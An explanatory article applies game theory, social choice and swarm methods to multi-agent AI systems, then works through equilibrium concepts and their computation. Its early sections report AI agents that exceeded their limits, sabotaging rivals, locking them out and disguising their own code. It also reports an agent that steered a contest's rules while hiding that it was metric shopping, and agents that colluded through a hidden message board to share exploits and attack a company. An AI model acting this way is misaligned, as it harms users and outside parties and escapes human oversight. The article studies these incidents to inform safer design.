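# Game theory, social choice and swarm intelligence in systems of multiple AI agents

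## Several agents with different goals in one environment

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment, so what each achieves depends partly on what the others do. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. In 2026 it is usually a language model with tools and a memory. Three older theories apply to these systems. Game theory is the study of strategic choice among parties with their own goals. Social choice theory is the study of procedures, such as voting, that turn many preferences into one decision. Swarm intelligence is the study of large groups, originally of insects, that coordinate through simple local rules.

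*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2026 that contains most of the relevant problems on a small scale. Anthropic researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held server software written in Python. The researchers told one copy to migrate that software to Rust, one to TypeScript and one to Go. No agent knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

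All the models came to treat the others' edits as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another, although nobody had told the agents to fight. Agents shut down rivals' programs, locked rivals out of the shared machine and disguised their own code as someone else's.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out, and by passivity when all but one gave up and refused to continue. It ended in a truce when every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

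Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not end at all. Sonnet 5 came second in truces, according to a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*. Anthropic argues that these results don't show that smarter models make peace, because its Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, and their greater skill at execution let them use force sooner. The 98% figure also comes from episodes in which Mythos 5 dealt with copies of itself. The experiment did not test how it would fare against an Opus 4.6 that keeps fighting.

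In many of the truces, agents apologised in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes they also organised a contest to measure how well the software performed in each language. One Rust agent proposed a contest because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The TypeScript and Go agents lost and conceded the codebase.

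### Values and rankings

The agents in the experiment had instructions but no numbers. The table below adds illustrative numbers, which do not come from Anthropic's data, so that the case can be used in calculations.

| | Rust | TypeScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent C | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Each entry is a payoff, a number for how good an outcome is for one agent, judged by that agent's own goal. This example adds second choices to the experiment, in which each agent had a single target. A might, for instance, work for someone who wants Rust but whose team at least reads TypeScript.

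The order of the numbers in a row gives a ranking. A ranks Rust first, then TypeScript, then Go. B ranks TypeScript, Go, Rust, and C ranks Go, Rust, TypeScript. The list of these rankings is the preference profile. It leaves out how strongly each agent prefers an option, so A's 9 for Rust and C's 5 for Go both become "first place".

If we keep the sizes of the agents' preferences, we can add them up. Rust is worth 10 to the group, TypeScript 8 and Go 7, so Rust looks best. But the sum is meaningful only if a point for A counts the same as a point for C, and an agent that expects the scores to be added has a reason to inflate its own. Rankings avoid both problems, but with this profile majority voting produces a cycle, in which each language loses to another. The opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* is three people whose rankings produce the same kind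 of cycle.

### Actions and the prisoner's dilemma

Agents choose among the moves open to them, called actions, and the combination of their actions determines the outcome. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a game: a set of players *N*, a set of strategies *S<sub>i</sub>* for each player *i*, and a payoff function *u<sub>i</sub>* that assigns player *i* a number for every combination of strategies. For a language model, the set of possible moves is practically unlimited because it includes any text the model could write. Any small table of moves is therefore a drastic simplification, and the results of the analysis depend heavily on which moves it includes.

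A payoff matrix can show the whole game when there are two agents with two actions each. Suppose A and B can each leave the other's work alone ("cooperate") or sabotage it ("defect"). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. These payoffs use a new scale, unrelated to the value table.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

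If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that another action gives A more whatever B chooses. B has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

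This is the prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever a lone defector gets the highest payoff, followed by each of two cooperators, then each of two defectors, then a lone cooperator, as with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a story that yields these numbers. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, each has 2 after a swap and 1 if both keep their caps. If only one hands over a cap, the person with both caps has 3 and the other has 0. Ordinary trade therefore has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and markets work only where something overcomes the incentive to defect.

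Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the prison story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Game theorists use the broader term "social dilemma" for any game, with any number of players, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

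As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument for defecting requires each player to know only their own payoffs, and they need not assume that the other is rational. One Mythos Preview agent in the experiment reasoned in a similar way. It considered cutting off the others' access and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against the prospect of "an infinite deploy war" that would leave the software unusable. This corresponds to the right-hand column of the matrix, where the others fight anyway and holding back is worse.

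One possible reason Mythos 5 almost always ended in a truce is that it was playing a different game. A payoff measures success by the agent's own goal, and that goal may include how well the others do. Hao and colleagues write such mixed motives as a weighted sum, with weight α on an agent's private payoff and 1 − α on a payoff that the whole team shares. If the team payoff is the average of the two numbers in a cell, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3α + 1.5(1 − α). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.5(1 − α) and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is better in both cases when α is below one third, so an agent that puts more than two thirds of its weight on the team payoff cooperates whatever the other does and no longer faces a dilemma.

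Agents that interact repeatedly over four hours can also retaliate against sabotage and reciprocate restraint, which they cannot do in a single round.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes some decision theorists' view that a player facing a near-duplicate should cooperate even in a single round. The duplicate will probably make the same choice, so the likely outcomes are 2 points each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting. Defenders of the dominance argument reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting adds a point whatever the other does. In practice, similarity has not reliably helped. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's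 total.

### Three questions about the same conflict

Game theorists ask what agents will do, given their payoffs and available actions, and can then ask what would happen under other rules. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, recommends giving agents only the permissions that a task requires and reserving sensitive actions for human approval. If this prevents both agents from locking each other out, it removes the "defect" row and column from the matrix. The only remaining outcome gives each agent a payoff of 2, though this does not settle which language is used.

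Which language *should* win is a question for social choice theory, which studies what a group ought to decide given its members' rankings or the full table of values, and by what procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century, with a revival in the 20th through Kenneth Arrow and others. Hammond and colleagues observe that its most prominent approaches assume a central decision maker who wants to aggregate everybody's preferences. That assumption fits the migration case badly, because the three Claude agents had no such decision maker. They had to agree on a procedure before they could use one, and the Rust agent's choice of test shows that agents will compete over the procedure as well as the outcome.

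Swarm methods are for systems with too many agents to negotiate with one another. Three agents form three pairs, but a hundred form 4,950, and a truce that needs everyone's consent becomes unworkable well before that. Swarm designers do without a general agreement or a central controller, and have each agent react only to its neighbours or to marks that others have left in the environment (stigmergy). The apologetic notes in the shared codebase were roughly this kind of mark. However, designers mostly assume that the agents share a goal, and A, B and C do not.

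### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the ways a group of agents can fail by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to align their behaviour to reach it. Two runners who both want the gold medal have symmetrical goals but not a shared one, because each prefers a different outcome. In one test, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Both models had the goal of clearing the road, and either convention would have worked if both had followed it. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

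Conflict is the corresponding failure among agents whose goals partly differ. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Suppose the three agents in the value table fight until no working software remains, and each gets 0. Switching to Rust would give A 9, B 0 and C 1, so the ruined codebase counts as conflict because A and C could gain without B losing anything.

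Now suppose instead that A locks the others out within minutes and finishes in Rust. This fits the definition of conflict only if the payoffs include the damage from the fight. Without the damage, the payoffs are again 9, 0 and 1, and no other language would give another agent more without giving A less. By the definition, there is then no conflict, which seems wrong because A won by force. If lost hours, disabled accounts and leftover hostile code take 1 point from each agent, the payoffs become 8, −1 and 0, and all three would have preferred Rust without the fight.

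Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, typically secret and at someone else's expense. The classic example is firms that jointly keep prices high. With AI systems, it may be hard to find any intent to collude or any law that forbids it. Anderson's August 2026 post *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently during a cybersecurity evaluation set up a hidden message board, shared exploits through it and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were doing it.

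Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents become more capable of communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with what people want. For the same reason, making each agent faithful to its user does not prevent conflict when users want different things.

The remedies also interfere with one another. Anderson reports OpenAI's view that training models to work as subordinates of an orchestrating agent helped make them so ready to defer to the group. Training them to stick to their own task should counter that but risks producing more turf wars. Even the contest among the Mythos 5 agents is hard to classify. It ended the fighting but left two users without the migration they had asked for, under rules the winner had helped write. The three users would probably be relieved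 if they all work for one company, but if they are competitors, two of them might well call it collusion.

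## Equilibrium concepts and what they predict

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has one action that is best whatever the other does, so the outcome is easy to predict. In most games the best action depends on what the others do, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent has a reason to change its own. They define equilibrium in several ways to suit different assumptions about who moves first and what the agents can observe.

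One small game can illustrate the differences between most equilibrium concepts. Agents A and B need the same server, and each can either insist on running its full job now or yield. If both insist, the server crashes and each gets 0. If only one insists, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both yield, they share the capacity and get 6 each.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
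| **A yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Game theorists call this game "chicken", and *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the same payoffs. An agent does better to insist if the other yields (a payoff of 7 rather than 6) and to yield if the other insists (2 rather than 0).

### Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. Write *s<sub>i</sub>*\* for agent *i*'s equilibrium strategy and *s<sub>−i</sub>*\* for everyone else's. The condition, for every agent *i* and every alternative strategy *s<sub>i</sub>*, is

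*u<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*\*, *s<sub>−i</sub>*\*) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>−i</sub>*\*).

A pure strategy is a single definite action. The server game has two equilibria in pure strategies: A insists and B yields, or the reverse. If both agents yield, they get the highest total payoff, 12, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could gain a point by insisting.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, so the equilibrium condition uses expected payoffs. Suppose B insists with probability *q*. A's expected payoff is 7(1 − *q*) from insisting and 2*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 4*q* from yielding. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so 7 − 7*q* = 6 − 4*q* and *q* = 1/3. By symmetry, A also insists with probability 1/3. Each agent's expected payoff is 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, about 4.67, and both agents insist, crashing the server, with probability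 1/9.

In a mixed equilibrium, B's probability of insisting depends on A's payoffs, because B's mixture has to leave A indifferent. If A's prize for winning rises from 7 to 10, the equation becomes 10 − 10*q* = 6 − 4*q*, so *q* = 2/3. In the new equilibrium A insists as often as before, B insists twice as often, and A's expected payoff falls to 10/3. Making victory more valuable to an agent can therefore help or hurt it, depending on which equilibrium is played.

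The concept fits agents that choose independently and correctly anticipate one another. Aumann asks why they should anticipate correctly. Agent A plays its part only if it believes agent B will play the matching part, and B does so because of what it believes about A. Aumann calls this kind of argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling", and finds it especially puzzling when a game has several equilibria.

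### What Nash proved

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The proof matches each combination of strategies with the combinations that are best replies to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination is a best reply to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

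A year later, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a more direct proof using a rule that shifts probability towards any action with a higher expected payoff than the agent's current mixture. If both agents in the server game insist half the time, the expected payoff is 3.5 for insisting, 4 for yielding and 3.75 for the mixture. The rule adds yielding's advantage over the mixture, 0.25, to the weight on yielding, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The probability of insisting drops from 0.5 to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. When both agents insist with probability 1/3, neither action does better than the mixture, so the rule changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every finite game has a point the rule leaves unchanged, and any such point is an equilibrium. Repeating the rule may not reach one, however, and finding an equilibrium is a separate problem.

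Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, allow a much stronger prediction. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

max<sub>σ₁</sub> min<sub>σ₂</sub> *U*₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min<sub>σ₂</sub> max<sub>σ₁</sub> *U*₁(σ₁, σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' mixed strategies and *U*₁ is the first player's expected payoff. The left side is the most that player 1 can guarantee itself, and the right side is the least to which player 2 can hold it.

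Suppose an attacking agent can target one of two servers, worth 3 and 1, while a defending agent can guard only one. The attacker gains the value of an unguarded target and nothing from a guarded one. Neither agent needs to predict the other's choice to limit its losses or secure a gain. The defender can hold the attacker's expected gain to 3/4 on either target by guarding the valuable server with probability 3/4. The attacker can secure the same expected gain, whichever server the defender guards, by attacking the valuable one with probability 1/4.

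As Nash notes, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of such a game, which need not hold in other games. The players can also choose their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. This fails in the server game, where both players get 0 if A insists with one pure equilibrium in mind and B insists with the other in mind.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

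Agents can often do better if their choices depend on a shared source of chance. For example, a device could pick one of three outcomes with equal probability and send each agent only its own part of the outcome.

| Probability | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0 | 1/3 |
| **A yields** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If A's recommendation is "insist", A knows that B's is "yield", so following it gives A 7 and deviating gives A 6. If A's recommendation is "yield", B's is equally likely to be "insist" or "yield", so A's expected payoff is (2 + 6)/2 = 4 from yielding and (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 from insisting. The same holds for B, so both follow the device's recommendations. Each has an expected payoff of (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5, which is more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

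This is a correlated equilibrium. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the device selects the combination of actions *a*. For every agent *i*, every recommended action *a<sub>i</sub>* and every alternative *b<sub>i</sub>*, the condition is

Σ<sub>*a<sub>−i</sub>*</sub> *p*(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*) [*u<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*) − *u<sub>i</sub>*(*b<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*)] ≥ 0.

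The recommendations must be private, because an agent that knew both were "yield" would insist. A public coin toss that decides which agent insists is also a correlated equilibrium, but it gives each agent an average payoff of only 4.5.

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) gives a formula for the device that maximises total payoff in games of this type. In the server game, this device tells both agents to yield half the time and tells each to insist alone a quarter of the time, which pays each agent 5.25 on average. Correlation can also lower payoffs. Suppose a device tells both agents to insist one-fifth of the time and tells each to insist alone two-fifths of the time. It also satisfies the condition, since neither agent gains by ignoring the device while the other follows it, but it pays each agent only 3.6 on average.

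People do not always follow the recommendations of such devices. Forges and Ray review a laboratory experiment with the game of chicken in which players followed about 75% of recommendations from devices that were correlated equilibria and 53% of those from devices that were not.

A coarse correlated equilibrium demands less. Each agent decides whether to commit to the device before it sees a recommendation, and committing must pay at least as much as any fixed action *b<sub>i</sub>*:

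Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*) *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) ≥ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*) *u<sub>i</sub>*(*b<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*).

The concept fits agents that hand over control in advance. It also describes the long-run average play of certain learning agents. With two actions per player the coarse condition is equivalent to the ordinary correlated one, so the server game cannot separate them. Forges and Ray use a game with three actions each:

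| | B left | B middle | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **A middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

A device picks one of the three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, with equal probability. If both agents commit to following it, each gets 4 on average, while an agent that refuses gets at most 8/3 if the other stays committed. But if B could see the recommendation "middle" before deciding whether to follow it, B would switch to "left" and get 4 instead of 2. The device therefore works only if the agents commit before seeing their recommendations. Without that commitment, the only correlated equilibrium is top and left, where each agent gets 3.

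*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) sets out how these concepts nest. Every pure Nash equilibrium is a mixed one in which each agent puts all its probability on one action. Every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are statistically independent, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated one. The wider sets give vaguer predictions but rest on weaker assumptions. Aumann proved that if agents start from the same probabilities over possible states of the world, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given its information, their play forms a correlated equilibrium. The agents don't need to know one another's strategies or to randomise, because the probabilities can describe what each agent doesn't know about the others.

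### When one agent moves first

Now suppose A moves first and B sees the move before replying. B's strategy specifies a reply to each of A's possible moves. Suppose B plans to insist whatever A does, and A therefore yields. This is a Nash equilibrium, since A would get 0 instead of 2 by insisting. But it depends on a threat that B would have no reason to carry out, because once A had insisted, B would do better to yield.

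A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring best replies from every point that play could reach, including points it never does reach. For every history of moves *h* that starts a subgame (a part of the game that can stand as a game of its own), every agent *i* and every alternative strategy σ<sub>*i*</sub>,

*U<sub>i</sub>*(σ<sub>*i*</sub>\*, σ<sub>*−i*</sub>\* | *h*) ≥ *U<sub>i</sub>*(σ<sub>*i*</sub>, σ<sub>*−i*</sub>\* | *h*).

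We can work backwards from B's choice. B yields if A insists and insists if A yields, so A gets 7 by insisting and 2 by yielding, and therefore insists. Every subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, but the reverse is not true. Designers can also use this kind of reasoning. Hao and colleagues describe MAC-SPGG, a sequential public-goods game for language-model agents in which the rewards make universal cooperation a subgame perfect equilibrium.

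A Stackelberg equilibrium applies when a leader can bind itself to a strategy and a follower then gives its best reply, BR. The leader chooses

σ<sub>*L*</sub>\* ∈ arg max<sub>σ<sub>*L*</sub></sub> *U<sub>L</sub>*(σ<sub>*L*</sub>, BR(σ<sub>*L*</sub>)).

In the server game, the leader commits to insisting and gets 7. An agent that revokes the others' access before negotiating, as some did in Anthropic's migration experiment, is roughly in the leader's position. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes work that applies the model inside a single system, treating text generation as a Stackelberg game with the procedure for choosing words as leader and an adversary as follower.

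A Stackelberg outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. In this example A leads:

| | B left | B right |
|---|---|---|
| **A up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

When both players move simultaneously, "up" is always better for A, so B chooses "left" and A gets 2. If A first makes a binding commitment to "down", B chooses "right" and A gets 3. A would then get 4 by switching to "up", so this outcome holds only if A cannot back out. The outcome is still a subgame perfect equilibrium of the larger game in which A's binding commitment is the first move.

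### Several equilibria and the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare 3.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, one in which both hunters hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 3. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, no hunter gains by switching to hare when the partner hunts stag, but a hunter who doubts that the partner will hunt stag may still choose hare. The definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another.

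John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff, as the stag equilibrium does here. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are uncertain what the others will do. If a hunter thinks the other is equally likely to choose either, hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 3. More generally, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Each hunter would lose 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium and 3 by deviating from the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 9, and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

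The risk grows with the size of the group. If everyone must take part to catch the stag, and each partner does so independently with probability 0.95, then five partners all take part with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so the stag is the better choice. With six partners the probability falls to about 0.74, and the stag is no longer the better choice.

Nash had already encountered this problem in 1951. One of his examples has two pure equilibria, with payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1), so neither payoff-dominates the other. Nash reported that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards one of them. That equilibrium is also risk-dominant, because the product of its deviation losses is 30, compared with 6 for the other.

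Equilibrium selection also complicates tests of language models. Sun and colleagues report that older models such as GPT-4 often missed the best action in two-by-two games, including the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. But the best action in that game depends on where a player believes the other will go, so a failure to meet may result from a poor guess about the partner rather than an inability to calculate.

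### The price of anarchy

An equilibrium can be stable and still waste a great deal. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, measure the waste by the price of anarchy, the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best outcome that a planner could impose:

price of anarchy = total cost of the worst equilibrium / lowest possible total cost.

*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) presents a classic example by the economist Arthur Pigou. One unit of traffic, made up of very many drivers who are each a tiny share of it, travels between two places, and each driver chooses one of two roads. The first always takes one hour. The second takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the traffic uses it. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour, which makes the total travel time 1.

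A planner would send a fraction *x* of the drivers along the second road to minimise the total travel time, *x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1. Setting the derivative, 2*x* − 1, to zero gives *x* = 1/2 and a total of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Under the plan, half the drivers would save half an hour and nobody's trip would take longer, but each driver on the slow road would want to switch.

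With many small users, 4/3 is the highest possible ratio on any network where travel time rises in a straight line with traffic. The ratio can be higher when travel time rises more steeply. It is about 3.5 if the second road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, and it grows without bound as the exponent rises. Adding a road can also make every trip slower. In Braess's paradox, every trip takes 1.5 hours until the network gains a connecting link that takes no time to cross. All drivers then reroute through the link, and every trip takes 2 hours.

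When each agent controls a sizeable share of the traffic, it matters again which equilibrium the agents reach. Roughgarden describes a triangular network with four such agents. The total cost is 4 if they all take their direct routes and 10 if they all take detours. Both outcomes are equilibria, because even when all take detours, no agent gains by switching routes alone. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, which here is 10/4, or 2.5.

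For payoffs, the ratio is the best total divided by the worst equilibrium total. In the server game, the pure equilibria total 9, so the ratio is 12/9, which happens to be 4/3 too. Counting correlated equilibria raises it to 12/7.2, or 5/3, because the harmful device gives each player only 3.6.

The measure covers only the costs the analyst includes, typically those of the players. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies harm to people outside the game. It calculates equilibria for language models that run social media accounts and choose which groups' opinions to reflect. In its formula, an account gains by appealing to large groups and loses by mixing inconsistent opinions or resembling other accounts. In some equilibria, every model ignores certain groups entirely. A single account would gain by appealing to an ignored group only if the benefit of differing from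 other accounts outweighed the loss from having a smaller audience. The prediction depends on these assumed payoffs, so it is a warning about incentives rather than an observation of deployed agents.

### Near-identical agents

Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make the same choice even when the alternatives are almost unlimited. In an early version of a test in which agents built a computer game, 30 agents came online at the same time and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build impressive things individually, over half the agents chose either ray tracers, which render images, or compilers that can compile themselves. The agents could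 talk to one another but still ran into similar failures.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. But agents that think alike are likely to change strategies together, which would explain the simultaneous defections in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Acting alike is useful when agents need to match, as in the stag hunt or in choosing a side of the road. In the server game, copies that always act alike get either 6 or 0. Acting alike is a problem when a good outcome requires agents to act differently. In an example from Roughgarden, four agents each choose one of six resources, and an agent's cost is the number of agents on its resource. Each agent's cost is 1 if they all choose different resources and 4 if they all choose the same one.

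Randomising helps only partly. If each agent picks a resource uniformly at random, the expected number of other agents on its resource is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, so its expected cost is 3/2. No other strategy shared by all the agents does better if they randomise independently. Nash proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which players in interchangeable positions use the same strategy. Copies therefore always have some equilibrium available, though it may be worse than the equilibria that give them different roles.

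To reach those, the agents need something that differs between them, such as a number, a starting time or a private recommendation. A public coin toss is not enough by itself, because two copies that both see heads can use the rule "on heads, A insists" only if each knows whether it is A. The randomness in a language model's output could also provide the difference if it were spread widely enough. But when 18 of 30 agents pick one name, the chance that two agents chosen at random both picked it is 35%. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, though still less than among people.

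The most wasteful failure involved a queue for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. When all copies use the same aggressive tactic, none gains an advantage over the others, but any copy that slowed down alone would probably lose its place. The queue therefore has both a symmetry problem and a social dilemma. Numbered time slots would solve the symmetry problem, but an agent could still gain by sending requests outside its slot. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

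## Computing and learning an equilibrium

An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if agents have some way to reach it. They can calculate one in advance from the payoffs, or they can play repeatedly and adjust to what happens. Both methods work well for some kinds of equilibrium and game, and badly for others.

### Equilibria by linear programming

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. Computers can solve very large ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, write *A<sub>ij</sub>* for player 1's payoff when player 1 takes action *i* and player 2 takes action *j*. Player 1 chooses probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, which are at least zero and sum to one, to

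maximise *v* subject to Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* *A<sub>ij</sub>* ≥ *v* for every *j*.

The number *v* is the payoff player 1 can guarantee. In the example with servers worth 3 and 1, let *p* be the probability that the attacker targets the server worth 3. The attacker's expected gain is 1 − *p* if the defender guards that server and 3*p* if the defender guards the other. Since *v* can't exceed either gain, its largest possible value is 3/4, at *p* = 1/4, as before.

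Correlated equilibria are also solutions to a linear program, whose unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of actions. In the server game, an agent that insists alone gets 7 and the other gets 2, while both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both insist. Suppose a device tells both to insist with probability *x*, only A with probability *y*, only B with probability *z*, and neither with probability *w*. Agent A follows its recommendations if *y* ≥ 2*x* and 2*z* ≥ *w*, and agent B does if *z* ≥ 2*x* and 2*y* ≥ *w*. Maximising the total payoff, 9*y* + 9*z* + 12*w*, gives *x* = 0, *y* = *z* = 1/4 and *w* = 1/2, which is the same device that Forges and Ray's formula gives.

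In November 2026 OpenAI produced a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, as the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of unknowns and conditions, not on how many digits the numbers have. The number of arithmetic steps needed to compute either kind of equilibrium now depends only on the size of the payoff table.

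A game's payoff table can be too large to write out. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion combinations of actions. In *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) showed how to find a correlated equilibrium without listing every combination when the game has a short description, for instance because each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. Finding the *best* correlated equilibrium is still hard in many of those games.

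### Why a Nash equilibrium is harder to find

In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, so the probability of each combination of actions is a product of unknowns and the conditions are no longer linear. With two agents, if we knew which actions each uses with positive probability, finding the probabilities would again be a linear program. But if each agent has 20 actions, there are about a million possible sets of actions for each, and about a trillion pairs of sets to try.

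Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that the problem is PPAD-complete for three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two. This means that there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions must exist because of an argument about paths in a network. The network is enormous, and each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so it consists only of separate paths, loops and isolated points. It isn't written out in full, but a short program can calculate the neighbours of any given point. Given the start of one path, the problem is to find the end of any path or the start of another. A solution must exist because the network is finite and the given path never runs into itself, so it has to stop somewhere.

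The obvious method is to follow the arrows, but the path may be too long to follow in practice. If each point has a 100-bit label, there are about 10³⁰ points, and a computer that checks a billion a second could take 40 trillion years. A faster method would have to exploit something in the program that computes the arrows.

"Complete" means that the Nash problem belongs to PPAD and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it. To prove the second part, Daskalakis and colleagues built small games whose equilibria perform arithmetic. Each player's probability of choosing an action represents a number, and the payoffs force another player's probability to equal, say, the sum or product of two such numbers. They linked many of these games to encode any network of arrows, so that an equilibrium of the large game identifies an end of a path. With three or more players, the equilibrium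 probabilities can be irrational, so the result concerns approximating equilibria to very high precision.

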